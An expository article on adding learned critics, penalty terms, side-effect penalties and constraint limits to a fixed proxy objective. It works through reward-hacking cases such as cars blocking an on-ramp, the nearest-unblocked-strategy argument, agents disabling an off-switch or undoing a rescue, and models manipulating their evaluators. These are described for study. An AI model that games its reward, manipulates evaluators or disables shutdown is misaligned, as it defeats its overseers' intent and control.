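# Correcting a fixed proxy objective by adding a learned critic or a penalty term

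## Why an objective cannot be changed, and what can be added to it

Most machine-learning systems use an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the model, decision rule or output with the best score on a numerical objective. The score has to be something a computer can calculate, such as clicks on a page or the average speed of traffic. It is usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective, which is what the designers want but typically cannot measure during training. In many systems, nobody can rewrite the proxy when it differs from the intended objective. Engineers then combine it with an add-on term, such as a penalty on some kind of behaviour or a learned model that scores behaviour, to bring the result closer to the intended objective.

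Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, where a program acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training produces a policy, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The optimiser looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function the designers wrote down is the proxy, and researchers call the unwritten one the true reward.

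### The blocked on-ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a standard example from a traffic simulation. One policy controls the acceleration of autonomous cars that have to merge from an on-ramp onto a motorway full of simulated human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the mean speed of all vehicles. Small neural networks learned to merge the cars, which slows the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp. Mean speed went up because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

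*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the damage in the same environment. The true reward is negative total commuting time. A policy that imitates human drivers scored −2,280. A policy that optimised mean speed alone scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. Training directly on the true reward, possible only because this is a simulator, gave −930.

Mean speed was a sensible proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving, a correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed in the simulator. But human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary driving provides almost no evidence about how well the proxy works when cars do that. The optimiser found behaviour of this kind, for which the correlation had never held.

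Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective in a way that lowers the intended objective or fails to serve it. It can appear suddenly. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four environments. Five led to a drop in true reward, and in four cases the drop came suddenly as the agents became more capable.

Choosing a better proxy has limited benefit, because almost any usable proxy leaves some room for hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because that reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though this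 leaves out the kitchen. This example considers only a few deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the comparison covers all policies, including those that randomise their actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equal. This standard is demanding, since a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if no optimiser would ever reach it.

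### Why the proxy stays as it is

The software around a model can lock in its objective. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) describe how teams write large amounts of "glue code" to move data in and out of a general-purpose package. They estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue. The glue ties the system to the package's peculiarities and makes it harder to adjust the objective function to the task. The model's architecture can have the same effect. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixes That Fail* that some components, such as the decision trees that many companies use to select features, are not differentiable. An error signal from the final goal cannot pass back through them, so each keeps its original training objective.

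In other systems, the objective is hard to change because others rely on the model's output. Wu and colleagues mention models with hundreds or thousands of downstream dependants. Sculley and colleagues add that many of these may be "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's predictions from a log or file without the model's owners knowing. A new objective would change the predictions for all of them at once, in ways nobody has tested.

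The objective may also belong to another organisation. A company that builds on a cloud provider's model has no say in how the provider trained it. The objective is "fixed" in the sense that the company cannot change it, though the provider still can. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) observe in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* that a prompt that worked before a vendor's update may behave differently after it.

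Researchers who study social media feeds usually cannot change the ranking objective because the platform owns it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) could not alter X's ranking algorithm, so for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* they wrote a browser extension that re-ordered the feed after X had delivered it. A language model scored political posts for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved the worst ones down. The experiment ran for ten days with 1,256 participants in two trials. In the trial that reduced exposure, participants saw 91% fewer such posts than a control group and rated the opposing party about two degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, a small effect with a wide margin of error. The researchers found no significant change in reposts or likes. In the parallel trial, which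 raised exposure, they had no access to X's full stock of posts and had to use posts from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by only 23%.

Finally, the intended quantity may be impossible to measure. Pan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system meant to serve users' well-being, which is hard to measure, so engineers use click-through rates or watch time instead. They can change this proxy but have nothing better to replace it with.

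Sometimes an objective can't be changed because its code is locked, other systems depend on it, or someone else owns it. A learned critic or penalty term gets around these obstacles because it leaves the original objective untouched. An unmeasurable goal is a deeper problem, because whoever builds the critic or penalty is missing the same information that the proxy's author was missing.

### Correction cascades

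The oldest way to add to a model that nobody wants to change is to train a second model on top of it. Sculley and colleagues describe a case where a model exists for problem A and a team needs to solve a slightly different problem, A′. The quick route is to train a small model that takes the first model's output as input and learns a correction. Another team with problem A″ then learns a correction to that correction. Sculley and colleagues call the result a correction cascade and warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

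Suppose a model underestimates delivery times for rural addresses by 10 minutes, and a correction model has learned to add 10 minutes there, so the combined error is zero. The owners of the original model then improve it, so that it underestimates rural times by only 4 minutes. The correction still adds 10 minutes because it was trained on the old model's errors, so rural estimates are now 6 minutes too high.

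Retraining the correction would fix this simple case, but it does not always work. Wu and colleagues studied a driving system in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images and a second uses the result to detect cars. They replaced the depth model with one that scored better on its own test (an error of 1.21, down from 1.28) and retrained the car detector to match. The detector's average precision still fell, from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was more accurate for near objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are fairly far away. The car detector is not strictly a correction model, but it depends on the model beneath it in the same way. The drop is modest and comes from a single system, so it shows that retraining can fail but gives little indication of how often.

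Sculley and colleagues offer two remedies: give the original model extra features so that it can learn the corrections itself, or pay for a separate model for A′. Extra features require editing the original, which is ruled out when the original is fixed. A separate model costs everything the correction was supposed to save. So cascades persist, and they have a present-day relative in systems built on language models. Hydari and colleagues describe "prompt cascades", in which teams keep adding instructions such as "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt. (Some recent writing uses the older term more loosely. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies "correction cascade" to any fix that introduces a new defect elsewhere.)

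### The general form

Most add-ons fit one formula. Write J(π) for the expected total proxy reward of a policy π, and C(π) for the add-on term, with higher values for worse behaviour. The optimiser then solves:

maximise J(π) − λ · C(π)

The penalty weight λ sets how much proxy reward the system should give up to reduce C by one unit. At λ = 0 the system behaves as it did without the penalty, and as λ grows the penalty dominates. In the traffic example, C could be the time cars spend standing on the ramp, and λ would set how much mean speed the system should give up to save one second of standing. Engineers may choose λ once or let it adjust during training until the policy meets a stated limit.

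An add-on can attach at several points, and each requires a different kind of access.

| Where it attaches | What the engineer changes | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score after each action becomes the proxy minus λ times the add-on | Access to the reward signal on its way to the optimiser |
| Loss | The training loss gains an extra term | Access to the training code, and a term with a usable gradient |
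| Training samples | Some examples drop out or count for less | Control of the training data |
| Outputs | Some finished outputs move down or never reach the user | Access to the outputs only |

When the add-on is applied to training samples or outputs, there is often no explicit weight λ. A cut-off score serves the same purpose, since a stricter cut-off increases the add-on's influence.

Whether a penalty goes into the reward or the loss depends on what the engineer can compute. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on the distance between a trained policy and a known, acceptable one. When they measured distance by the probabilities of single actions, they could compute it directly from the two networks and put it into the loss. There is no direct formula for the difference in how often the policies visit each situation over time, so they trained another network to estimate it and subtracted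 the estimate from the reward.

That additional network is a critic, a word with two meanings in this field, and a single training run may contain both kinds. In "actor-critic" reinforcement learning, which Pan and colleagues used for some of their agents, the critic is a value function. It predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given situation onward, which makes training more stable. It learns from the same reward as the policy, so if that reward is mean speed, a perfect value function will predict a high score for blocking the ramp. A critic in the add-on sense is a learned model that scores behaviour or outputs by some standard other than the proxy, so it can give a low score to a policy that scores well on the proxy.

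### Any goal is the proxy plus a correction

An add-on can in principle turn a bad proxy into any goal whatsoever. Let r be the true reward for a step and p the proxy reward for the same step, and define g as r − p. Then:

r = p + g

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) builds on this identity by learning g from people's comparisons of behaviour. In the general form above, this means setting λ to 1 and using −g as the penalty at each step. The identity holds for any proxy, including mean speed, a constant, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

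For the same reason, the identity does not guarantee that g is simpler than the intended objective r. If the proxy is a constant, g is as complicated as r and the proxy doesn't help. A proxy is useful when g is simpler than r. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this is common, because a proxy can produce terrible behaviour and still need correcting in only a few kinds of situation. In the motorway example, g could be close to constant for normal driving and very negative for a blocked ramp.

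The identity also assumes that a true reward exists. Skalse and colleagues note that the usual step-by-step reward functions cannot express every ranking of policies. For example, someone might want a robot to turn the same way at two junctions without caring which way. No sum of separate rewards for the two turns can rank both matching pairs above both mixed ones. A correction of the form g cannot express such a goal either.

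*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted mixture, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an output and s is a spurious feature that earned approval in the training data. Subtracting this mixture from q gives g = (1 − α)(q − s), so the correction gets larger in magnitude as q and s diverge. It matters most for unacceptable outputs that are rich in the spurious feature, because they need a large negative correction and optimising the mixture pushes a system toward them.

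The difficulty therefore lies in obtaining g and using it, and there are three questions to put to any method.

To learn g, the method needs information such as human judgements, examples of acceptable behaviour, or a rule that someone wrote down. Using any of these sources requires an assumption about how it relates to the intended objective, and that assumption may be impossible to check when nobody measures the intended objective.

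With the exact g, the right weight is 1. A real add-on is an approximation on its own scale, so someone has to choose its weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe why this is hard for penalties that keep a policy close to a reference policy. A heavy penalty limits performance to roughly the reference policy's level, while a light one allows reward hacking again. Laidlaw and colleagues object that hard limits only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints and weights.

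Suppose we add a learned correction ĝ to the proxy p to approximate the exact correction g = r − p, where r is the intended objective. The optimiser then maximises p + ĝ, which equals r + (ĝ − g), the intended objective plus the error in the correction. It therefore tends to find behaviour that the correction scores too highly. Pan and colleagues raised this problem about their own detectors of aberrant policies, which would have to withstand attack if they became part of the training objective. Even without that pressure, each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

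Some evidence from language models suggests that heavier optimisation brings more exploitation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test of tool-using models in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This is only one pair of models, and the survey calls the comparison only suggestive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a further stage, in which a policy learns to manipulate its evaluator as well. A critic that was accurate when training began may be wrong about the very behaviour that training later produces.

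## Penalties with a fixed weight

The simplest way to use an add-on term is to fix its weight λ before training. If the resulting policy still misbehaves, raising λ can fail to correct it, even when the critic gives the worst behaviour the worst score.

### Four driving policies and one critic

The table below uses invented numbers to compare four things that the autonomous cars on the on-ramp might do. In "crawling past the ramp", the cars keep moving, but so slowly that the people behind them are almost as stuck as if the ramp were blocked. The proxy is mean traffic speed, the intended value reflects everyone's journey time, and the critic score runs from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (very bad). The last three columns give the total that the optimiser maximises, which is the proxy minus λ times the critic score, for three values of the weight λ.

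| Policy | Proxy | Intended value | Critic score | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth merging | 12 | 13 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 11 | 7 |
| Crawling past the ramp | 18 | −25 | 0.2 | 17.8 | 16 | 8 |
| Blocking the ramp | 20 | −30 | 1 | 19 | 10 | −30 |

Blocking and crawling tie when 20 − λ = 18 − 0.2λ, which gives λ = 2.5. Crawling and ordinary driving tie when 18 − 0.2λ = 10, which gives λ = 40. So blocking scores highest when λ is below 2.5, crawling when it is between 2.5 and 40, and ordinary driving when it is above 40.

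Smooth merging is the best policy by intended value, but it doesn't win at any λ. It beats ordinary driving only when λ is below 20 and beats crawling only when λ is above 60. The weight λ sets how much proxy a policy must gain to offset each unit of critic score. Compared with ordinary driving, smooth merging gains 2 units of proxy for 0.1 of critic score, or 20 per unit, while crawling gains 8 for 0.2, or 40 per unit. Whenever λ is low enough for smooth merging to beat ordinary driving, crawling therefore scores higher than both.

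The fault therefore lies in the critic's scores, and no choice of λ can fix it. An exact correction would charge crawling 43 (the gap between 18 and −25) and blocking 50, which is nearly the same. This critic charges crawling only a fifth as much as blocking. If it scored crawling at 0.5, smooth merging would win for weights between 15 and 20. (Among these four policies, a ban on critic scores above 0.1 would also select smooth merging, which is one motive for using limits instead of weights.)

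The engineers might not notice that anything is wrong. Suppose they raise λ from 0 to 3. The critic score falls from 1 to 0.2 and mean speed drops by only a tenth, so the penalty looks successful on both numbers they can measure. But the intended value, which they cannot measure, has risen only from −30 to −25.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The switch from blocking to crawling illustrates an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. If an optimiser ranks some behaviour X highest and engineers add a penalty that covers X, the new top-ranked behaviour is likely to be a very similar one, X′, that the penalty misses. This is because whatever gave X its high proxy score, in this case an empty motorway, is usually true of similar behaviours too.

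The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 units for doing that. When it plans to use cocaine instead, they penalise every prohibited drug. It then considers inventing a new drug, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying humans to do it, and running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After the last patch, the AI goes back to harmless favours and all seems well. Later it becomes capable enough to think of altering brains directly, and by then nobody can edit its goal.

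Each patch in this story works for the options the AI can think of at the time and fails when it can think of more. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that a more capable version of the system will also behave well. Pan and colleagues saw true reward drop suddenly as their agents became more capable, which is consistent with this, though their experiments did not involve patches.

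Arbital gives three preconditions:

- The system searches for whatever best meets some criterion, so that when one option is closed it can find another that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, a penalty for playing in the centre works as intended, because anyone can check that no other square is a disguised centre.
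- Nobody has given the system an exact definition of value for the domain. A chess program does have one, since the rules define checkmate, so its programmers do not need an endless series of patches to say which final positions count as winning.

Similarly, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to a close variant that obeys the letter of the law. In an early case from AI, around 1980, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could trade places with the fuel tenders behind the lines. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow this manoeuvre down. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One let a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

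The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that he largely accepted the argument but doubted it would matter in practice. He thought nobody was likely to build a system that maximises something minus ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". But engineers who cannot edit the proxy may only be able to add terms to it.

How much the argument proves depends on the second precondition, a rich domain, because domains vary widely in richness. The first holds for any strong optimiser, and the third holds whenever the intended objective goes unmeasured. Fixed penalties can work well where a rule can identify the bad action exactly. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents to carry out tasks by typing commands into a real computer shell. A simple program checked each command and subtracted a fixed penalty for destructive ones, such as deleting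 a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success stayed about the same, though it was very low in both cases (10% and 12%), and the agents took about three times as many productive actions. The violation count includes only violations the program can recognise, so it would miss destructive actions outside the program's rules.

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has suggested using the patches as evidence. Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and they add a rule for each. The robot could instead infer what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Even a single rule requires some learning of this kind, because the robot has to recognize white vases in any room and any light. Armstrong left open whether the method could extend to human values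 in general, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

This is promising when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the patches. For example, "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The ramp is harder because a patch against blocking fits both "cars on the ramp must keep moving" and "people on the ramp must not be held up". The first rule is easier to compute from sensor readings, but cars can satisfy it by crawling. Another patch could separate the two rules, but somebody would first have to notice the crawling. The learned pattern is also a critic, and the optimiser can exploit its errors. Armstrong's proposal would probably reduce the number of patches a system needs, perhaps by a lot, but it wouldn't remove the need for them.

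### Terms that never change the best policy

Engineers also add terms to a reward to speed up learning. An agent that is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never find it, so they give it small bonuses along the way, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping can itself cause reward hacking. If a car gets a bonus each time it passes a marker on its route and loses nothing by going back, it can earn more by driving back and forth over the marker than by reaching its destination.

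Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are free of this problem. Let Φ be a "potential", any function that assigns a number to each state of the environment. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward:

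F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F leaves the best policies unchanged for any Φ. Conversely, for any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment in which adding it makes an inferior policy the best one. Ng and colleagues note that known "bugs" in shaping come from bonuses that do not have this form.

The first half follows from adding up the extra rewards over time:

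[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy begins in the same starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. (If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state is left over, and the guarantee requires that potential to be zero.)

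An engineer might try to discourage blocking with a term of this form, setting Φ to −5 whenever cars block the ramp and to 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The policy receives a penalty of 4.95 at the step when the ramp becomes blocked, then a reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 at every later step that it stays blocked. If the ramp stays blocked forever, the discounted sum of these small rewards is also 4.95, which cancels the penalty.

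Potential-based shaping provably never changes the best policy, so it cannot repair a wrong goal. If blocking the ramp is the best policy when the reward is mean speed, it is still the best policy after any amount of shaping. Shaping may change which policy an imperfect optimiser reaches in limited time, but the theorem does not guarantee a better one.

Unusually, engineers can check the theorem's main assumption without measuring the intended objective, by looking at the formula of the term they added. But the theorem guarantees only that the proxy's ranking of policies is preserved. A term meant to correct the proxy has to change that ranking, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and its safety depends on how well it tracks the intended objective.

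### Charging for side effects

The penalties discussed so far require someone to name the fault. Side-effect penalties instead apply to any change the agent makes to its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the idea by dividing the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how to treat the rest of the environment. Designers usually know the task, but the second part is much harder to write because it has to cover everything that might go wrong. A penalty for disturbing the environment is a rough substitute for that part, because people have generally arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

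Attainable utility preservation (AUP), a leading version, measures disturbance by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019, *Conservative Agency*). Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. The reasoning is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the intended one, even though nobody has written that goal down.

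The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Write ∅ for the action of doing nothing. Then:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here R is the proxy reward and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction is the change as a share of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 after doing nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, lowers them to 4 and 9, so the penalty is 7, or 35% of the scale. Pushing the crate sideways lowers one goal to 9.5 and leaves the other unchanged, so the penalty is 0.5, or 2.5% of the scale.

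Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Penalizing gains matters because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off could keep its abilities by disabling the off-switch. That is a gain compared with being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful improvements to the environment.

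Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a side effect that the reward ignores, such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling the off-switch. They used λ = 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals. An ordinary agent reached the best outcome in two of the five worlds, and an AUP agent that planned ahead with a perfect model reached it in all five. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch affected its abilities only after a delay. Surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough, which supports the assumption that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, at least in worlds with a few dozen states. The paper's theorems establish only that the learning process converges, not that the resulting policy avoids harm.

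In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a larger test using SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. They rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and measured how much the agents disturbed green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The penalty used only one auxiliary goal, a number that a neural network had learned to compute from random exploration. In the task with the most unpredictable environment, the AUP agent collected 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. In a task that involved removing red cells, it eliminated only a quarter of the side effects. The researchers tuned the settings on one task and reused them on the others, so these results are a fairer guide to new environments than if they had tuned the settings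 for each task.

Two features of AUP limit its use with a fixed proxy. Turner and colleagues designed it for a process in which the designers watch the agent, find mistakes and correct the reward function, so the agent's job is to avoid irreversible damage in the meantime. With a fixed proxy, that correction never comes. AUP also penalizes easily reversed actions only lightly, so it is better suited to preventing broken vases than blocked ramps. Cars that block a ramp can drive off at any moment, so their abilities hardly change, and most of the harm is the time other people lose.

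### What the agent is compared with

Any side-effect penalty needs a baseline, the state of the world against which it measures change. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared three baselines and found that the wrong one gives the agent a reason to do harm.

| Baseline | The penalty compares the current state with | What can go wrong |
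|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent stops changes that other people or natural processes would have caused |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent finishes its task and then undoes the result |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself, and doing nothing may be dangerous |

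They tested the first problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so with the starting state as the baseline, agents under two of the three penalties, one of them a form of AUP, took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the bad one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

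In the second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Under most versions of the penalty that used the inaction baseline, the agent lifted the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break. These penalties treated an intact vase as a lasting deviation because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. In both tests, adding the penalty caused harm that the agent had mostly avoided under the original reward.

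The stepwise baseline passed both tests because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, the penalty must compare what happens over the following steps with what would have happened if the agent had left the vase alone.

But some undoing is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the future breakage when the agent opens the door, and closing the door does not remove that penalty. They conclude that none of these baselines allows the useful kind of undoing while preventing the harmful kind.

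Driving shows a more serious difficulty, because a car on a motorway whose controller does nothing will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if "doing nothing" on the on-ramp leaves stationary cars where they are, the baseline is a blocked ramp, and the penalty applies to merging but not to blocking the ramp. A competent driver might be a better baseline, but somebody would have to supply one, much as somebody has to supply the reference policy when the penalty is for leaving it.

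### Choosing the weight

Even with a good baseline and a good measure of impact, someone has to set the penalty weight λ. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but also ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty was then 1 before weighting, so the net reward was 1 − λ. In SafeLife, they used a final weight of 0.1 by default. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

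Language models can respond to heavy penalties in the same way. Li and Shi found that training on penalties alone, with no task reward, reduced task success to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a text-writing model with separate penalties for repetition, lack of variety, empty answers and echoing its input. The combined penalties outweighed the available rewards of about 0.1 to 0.8, and the model settled on echoing familiar text, which the penalties were meant to prevent. The developers then cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

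Even a moderate penalty weight can make agents less helpful overall. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty for this harm cut its rate in the risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%), so part of the reduction in harm came from helping less.

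At the other extreme, the penalty may be too small to offset the gain in proxy score. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against penalties for breaking rules when the reward has no upper limit, since a large enough reward can always make a violation worthwhile. When rewards are bounded, a heavy enough penalty does outweigh them, under certain conditions. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for how heavy it must be. For every alternative to a safe baseline action, the formula divides the gain in proxy score by the penalty. Once λ reaches the largest of these ratios, the system always chooses the baseline. In the four-policy table, with ordinary driving as the baseline, the ratios are 20 for smooth merging, 40 for crawling and 10 for blocking, so the threshold is 40.

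The proof assumes that every departure from the baseline carries some penalty. If the critic scored crawling at 0, crawling would keep its total of 18 however high the weight was raised, and the optimiser would choose it whenever λ was above 2. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Even when the assumption holds, the proof guarantees only the baseline's behaviour, and using it to set λ in advance requires a bound on the gain-to-penalty ratio of every action the optimiser might find.

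Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a very large λ and lowering it until the system does something useful. With the numbers in the table, the system continues ordinary driving until λ falls below 40, then switches straight to crawling, and the intended value drops from 10 to −25. If the critic had scored crawling at 0.5, the system would have switched first to smooth merging, at λ = 20, and an engineer could have stopped there. Lowering λ this way is safe only if the critic penalizes harmful policies enough, relative to what they gain, for a useful policy to appear first.

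Published experiments can hide the difficulty of choosing a weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in their grid worlds and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but it relies on a measurement that is missing when a proxy stands in for an unmeasured goal.

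Overman and Bayati argue that the original AUP offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety. Their alternative raises λ after each observed violation and lowers it otherwise. They tested it on a text adventure game in which some choices are unethical. An agent with no penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0 points. With a target rate of 15%, adjusting λ reduced violations to 12.7% at about the same reward (55.5). With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always taking the least harmful option. The method requires a check after each action for whether a violation occurred. In this game, the agent's own language model made that judgement in separate calls.

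## Limits instead of weights

Instead of choosing how much the critic score should count, engineers can choose how high it may go. The optimiser then solves a constrained problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε

Here J(π) is the proxy, C(π) is the critic score and ε is the limit. A limit has the same units as the critic score, so anyone can check whether a finished policy meets it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that deep learning should start from this form whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Part of the argument concerns accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but can be mistaken for routine tuning.

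### How the multiplier works

Standard training software optimises a single number and has no place for a separate limit. The usual solution is to turn the limit back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This changing weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and the procedure repeats a short loop:

1. Start with λ = 0, so that the optimiser at first sees only the proxy.
2. Let the optimiser take a step that increases J(π) − λ · C(π).
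3. Measure the critic score C(π) of the current policy.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − ε)), where η is a small positive step size, and go back to step 2.

If the score is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty gets heavier. If the score is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero, and the proxy has more influence on the optimisation. With ε = 0.15 and η = 10, for example, a policy that scores 1 raises λ by 8.5, and one that scores 0.1 lowers it by 0.5. Setting η = 0 keeps λ constant, which gives a fixed penalty. In two tests by Ramirez and colleagues, training with a multiplier took only about 5% and 2% longer than training with a fixed weight.

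### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable problem to show that a limit can produce a solution that no fixed weight produces. The problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.6. Here cos x stands for the training loss and sin x for the critic score. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin 0.6, or about 0.64, where cos x = 0.8.

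The multiplier at this solution is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which means that loosening the limit by a tiny amount would lower cos x by 0.75 times that amount. An engineer who knew this number in advance might try it as a fixed weight and minimise cos x + 0.75 sin x. The table shows what would happen, and its last column shows a different penalty that applies only to the part of sin x above 0.6.

| x | cos x | sin x | cos x + 0.75 sin x | cos x + 3 · max(0, sin x − 0.6) |
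|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| arcsin 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

At a weight of 0.75, the correct answer has the highest penalised loss of any x in the range. No other weight works either, because the curve cos x + c · sin x bulges upward for every weight c, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the optimiser goes to π/2 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it goes to 0 and gives up far more than the limit requires.

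A multiplier that follows the loop above also fails here. When λ reaches 0.75, the correct x is at the top of a hill, so a procedure that moves downhill moves away from it. In the tests, x either oscillated around the answer or stopped at one end. It converged only with damping, which makes the weight depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. This is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared term such as (k/2) · (sin x − 0.6)² to the loss. With λ at 0.75, the squared term turns the hilltop into the bottom of a valley once k exceeds about 2. With damped updates, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

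### Evidence on tuning

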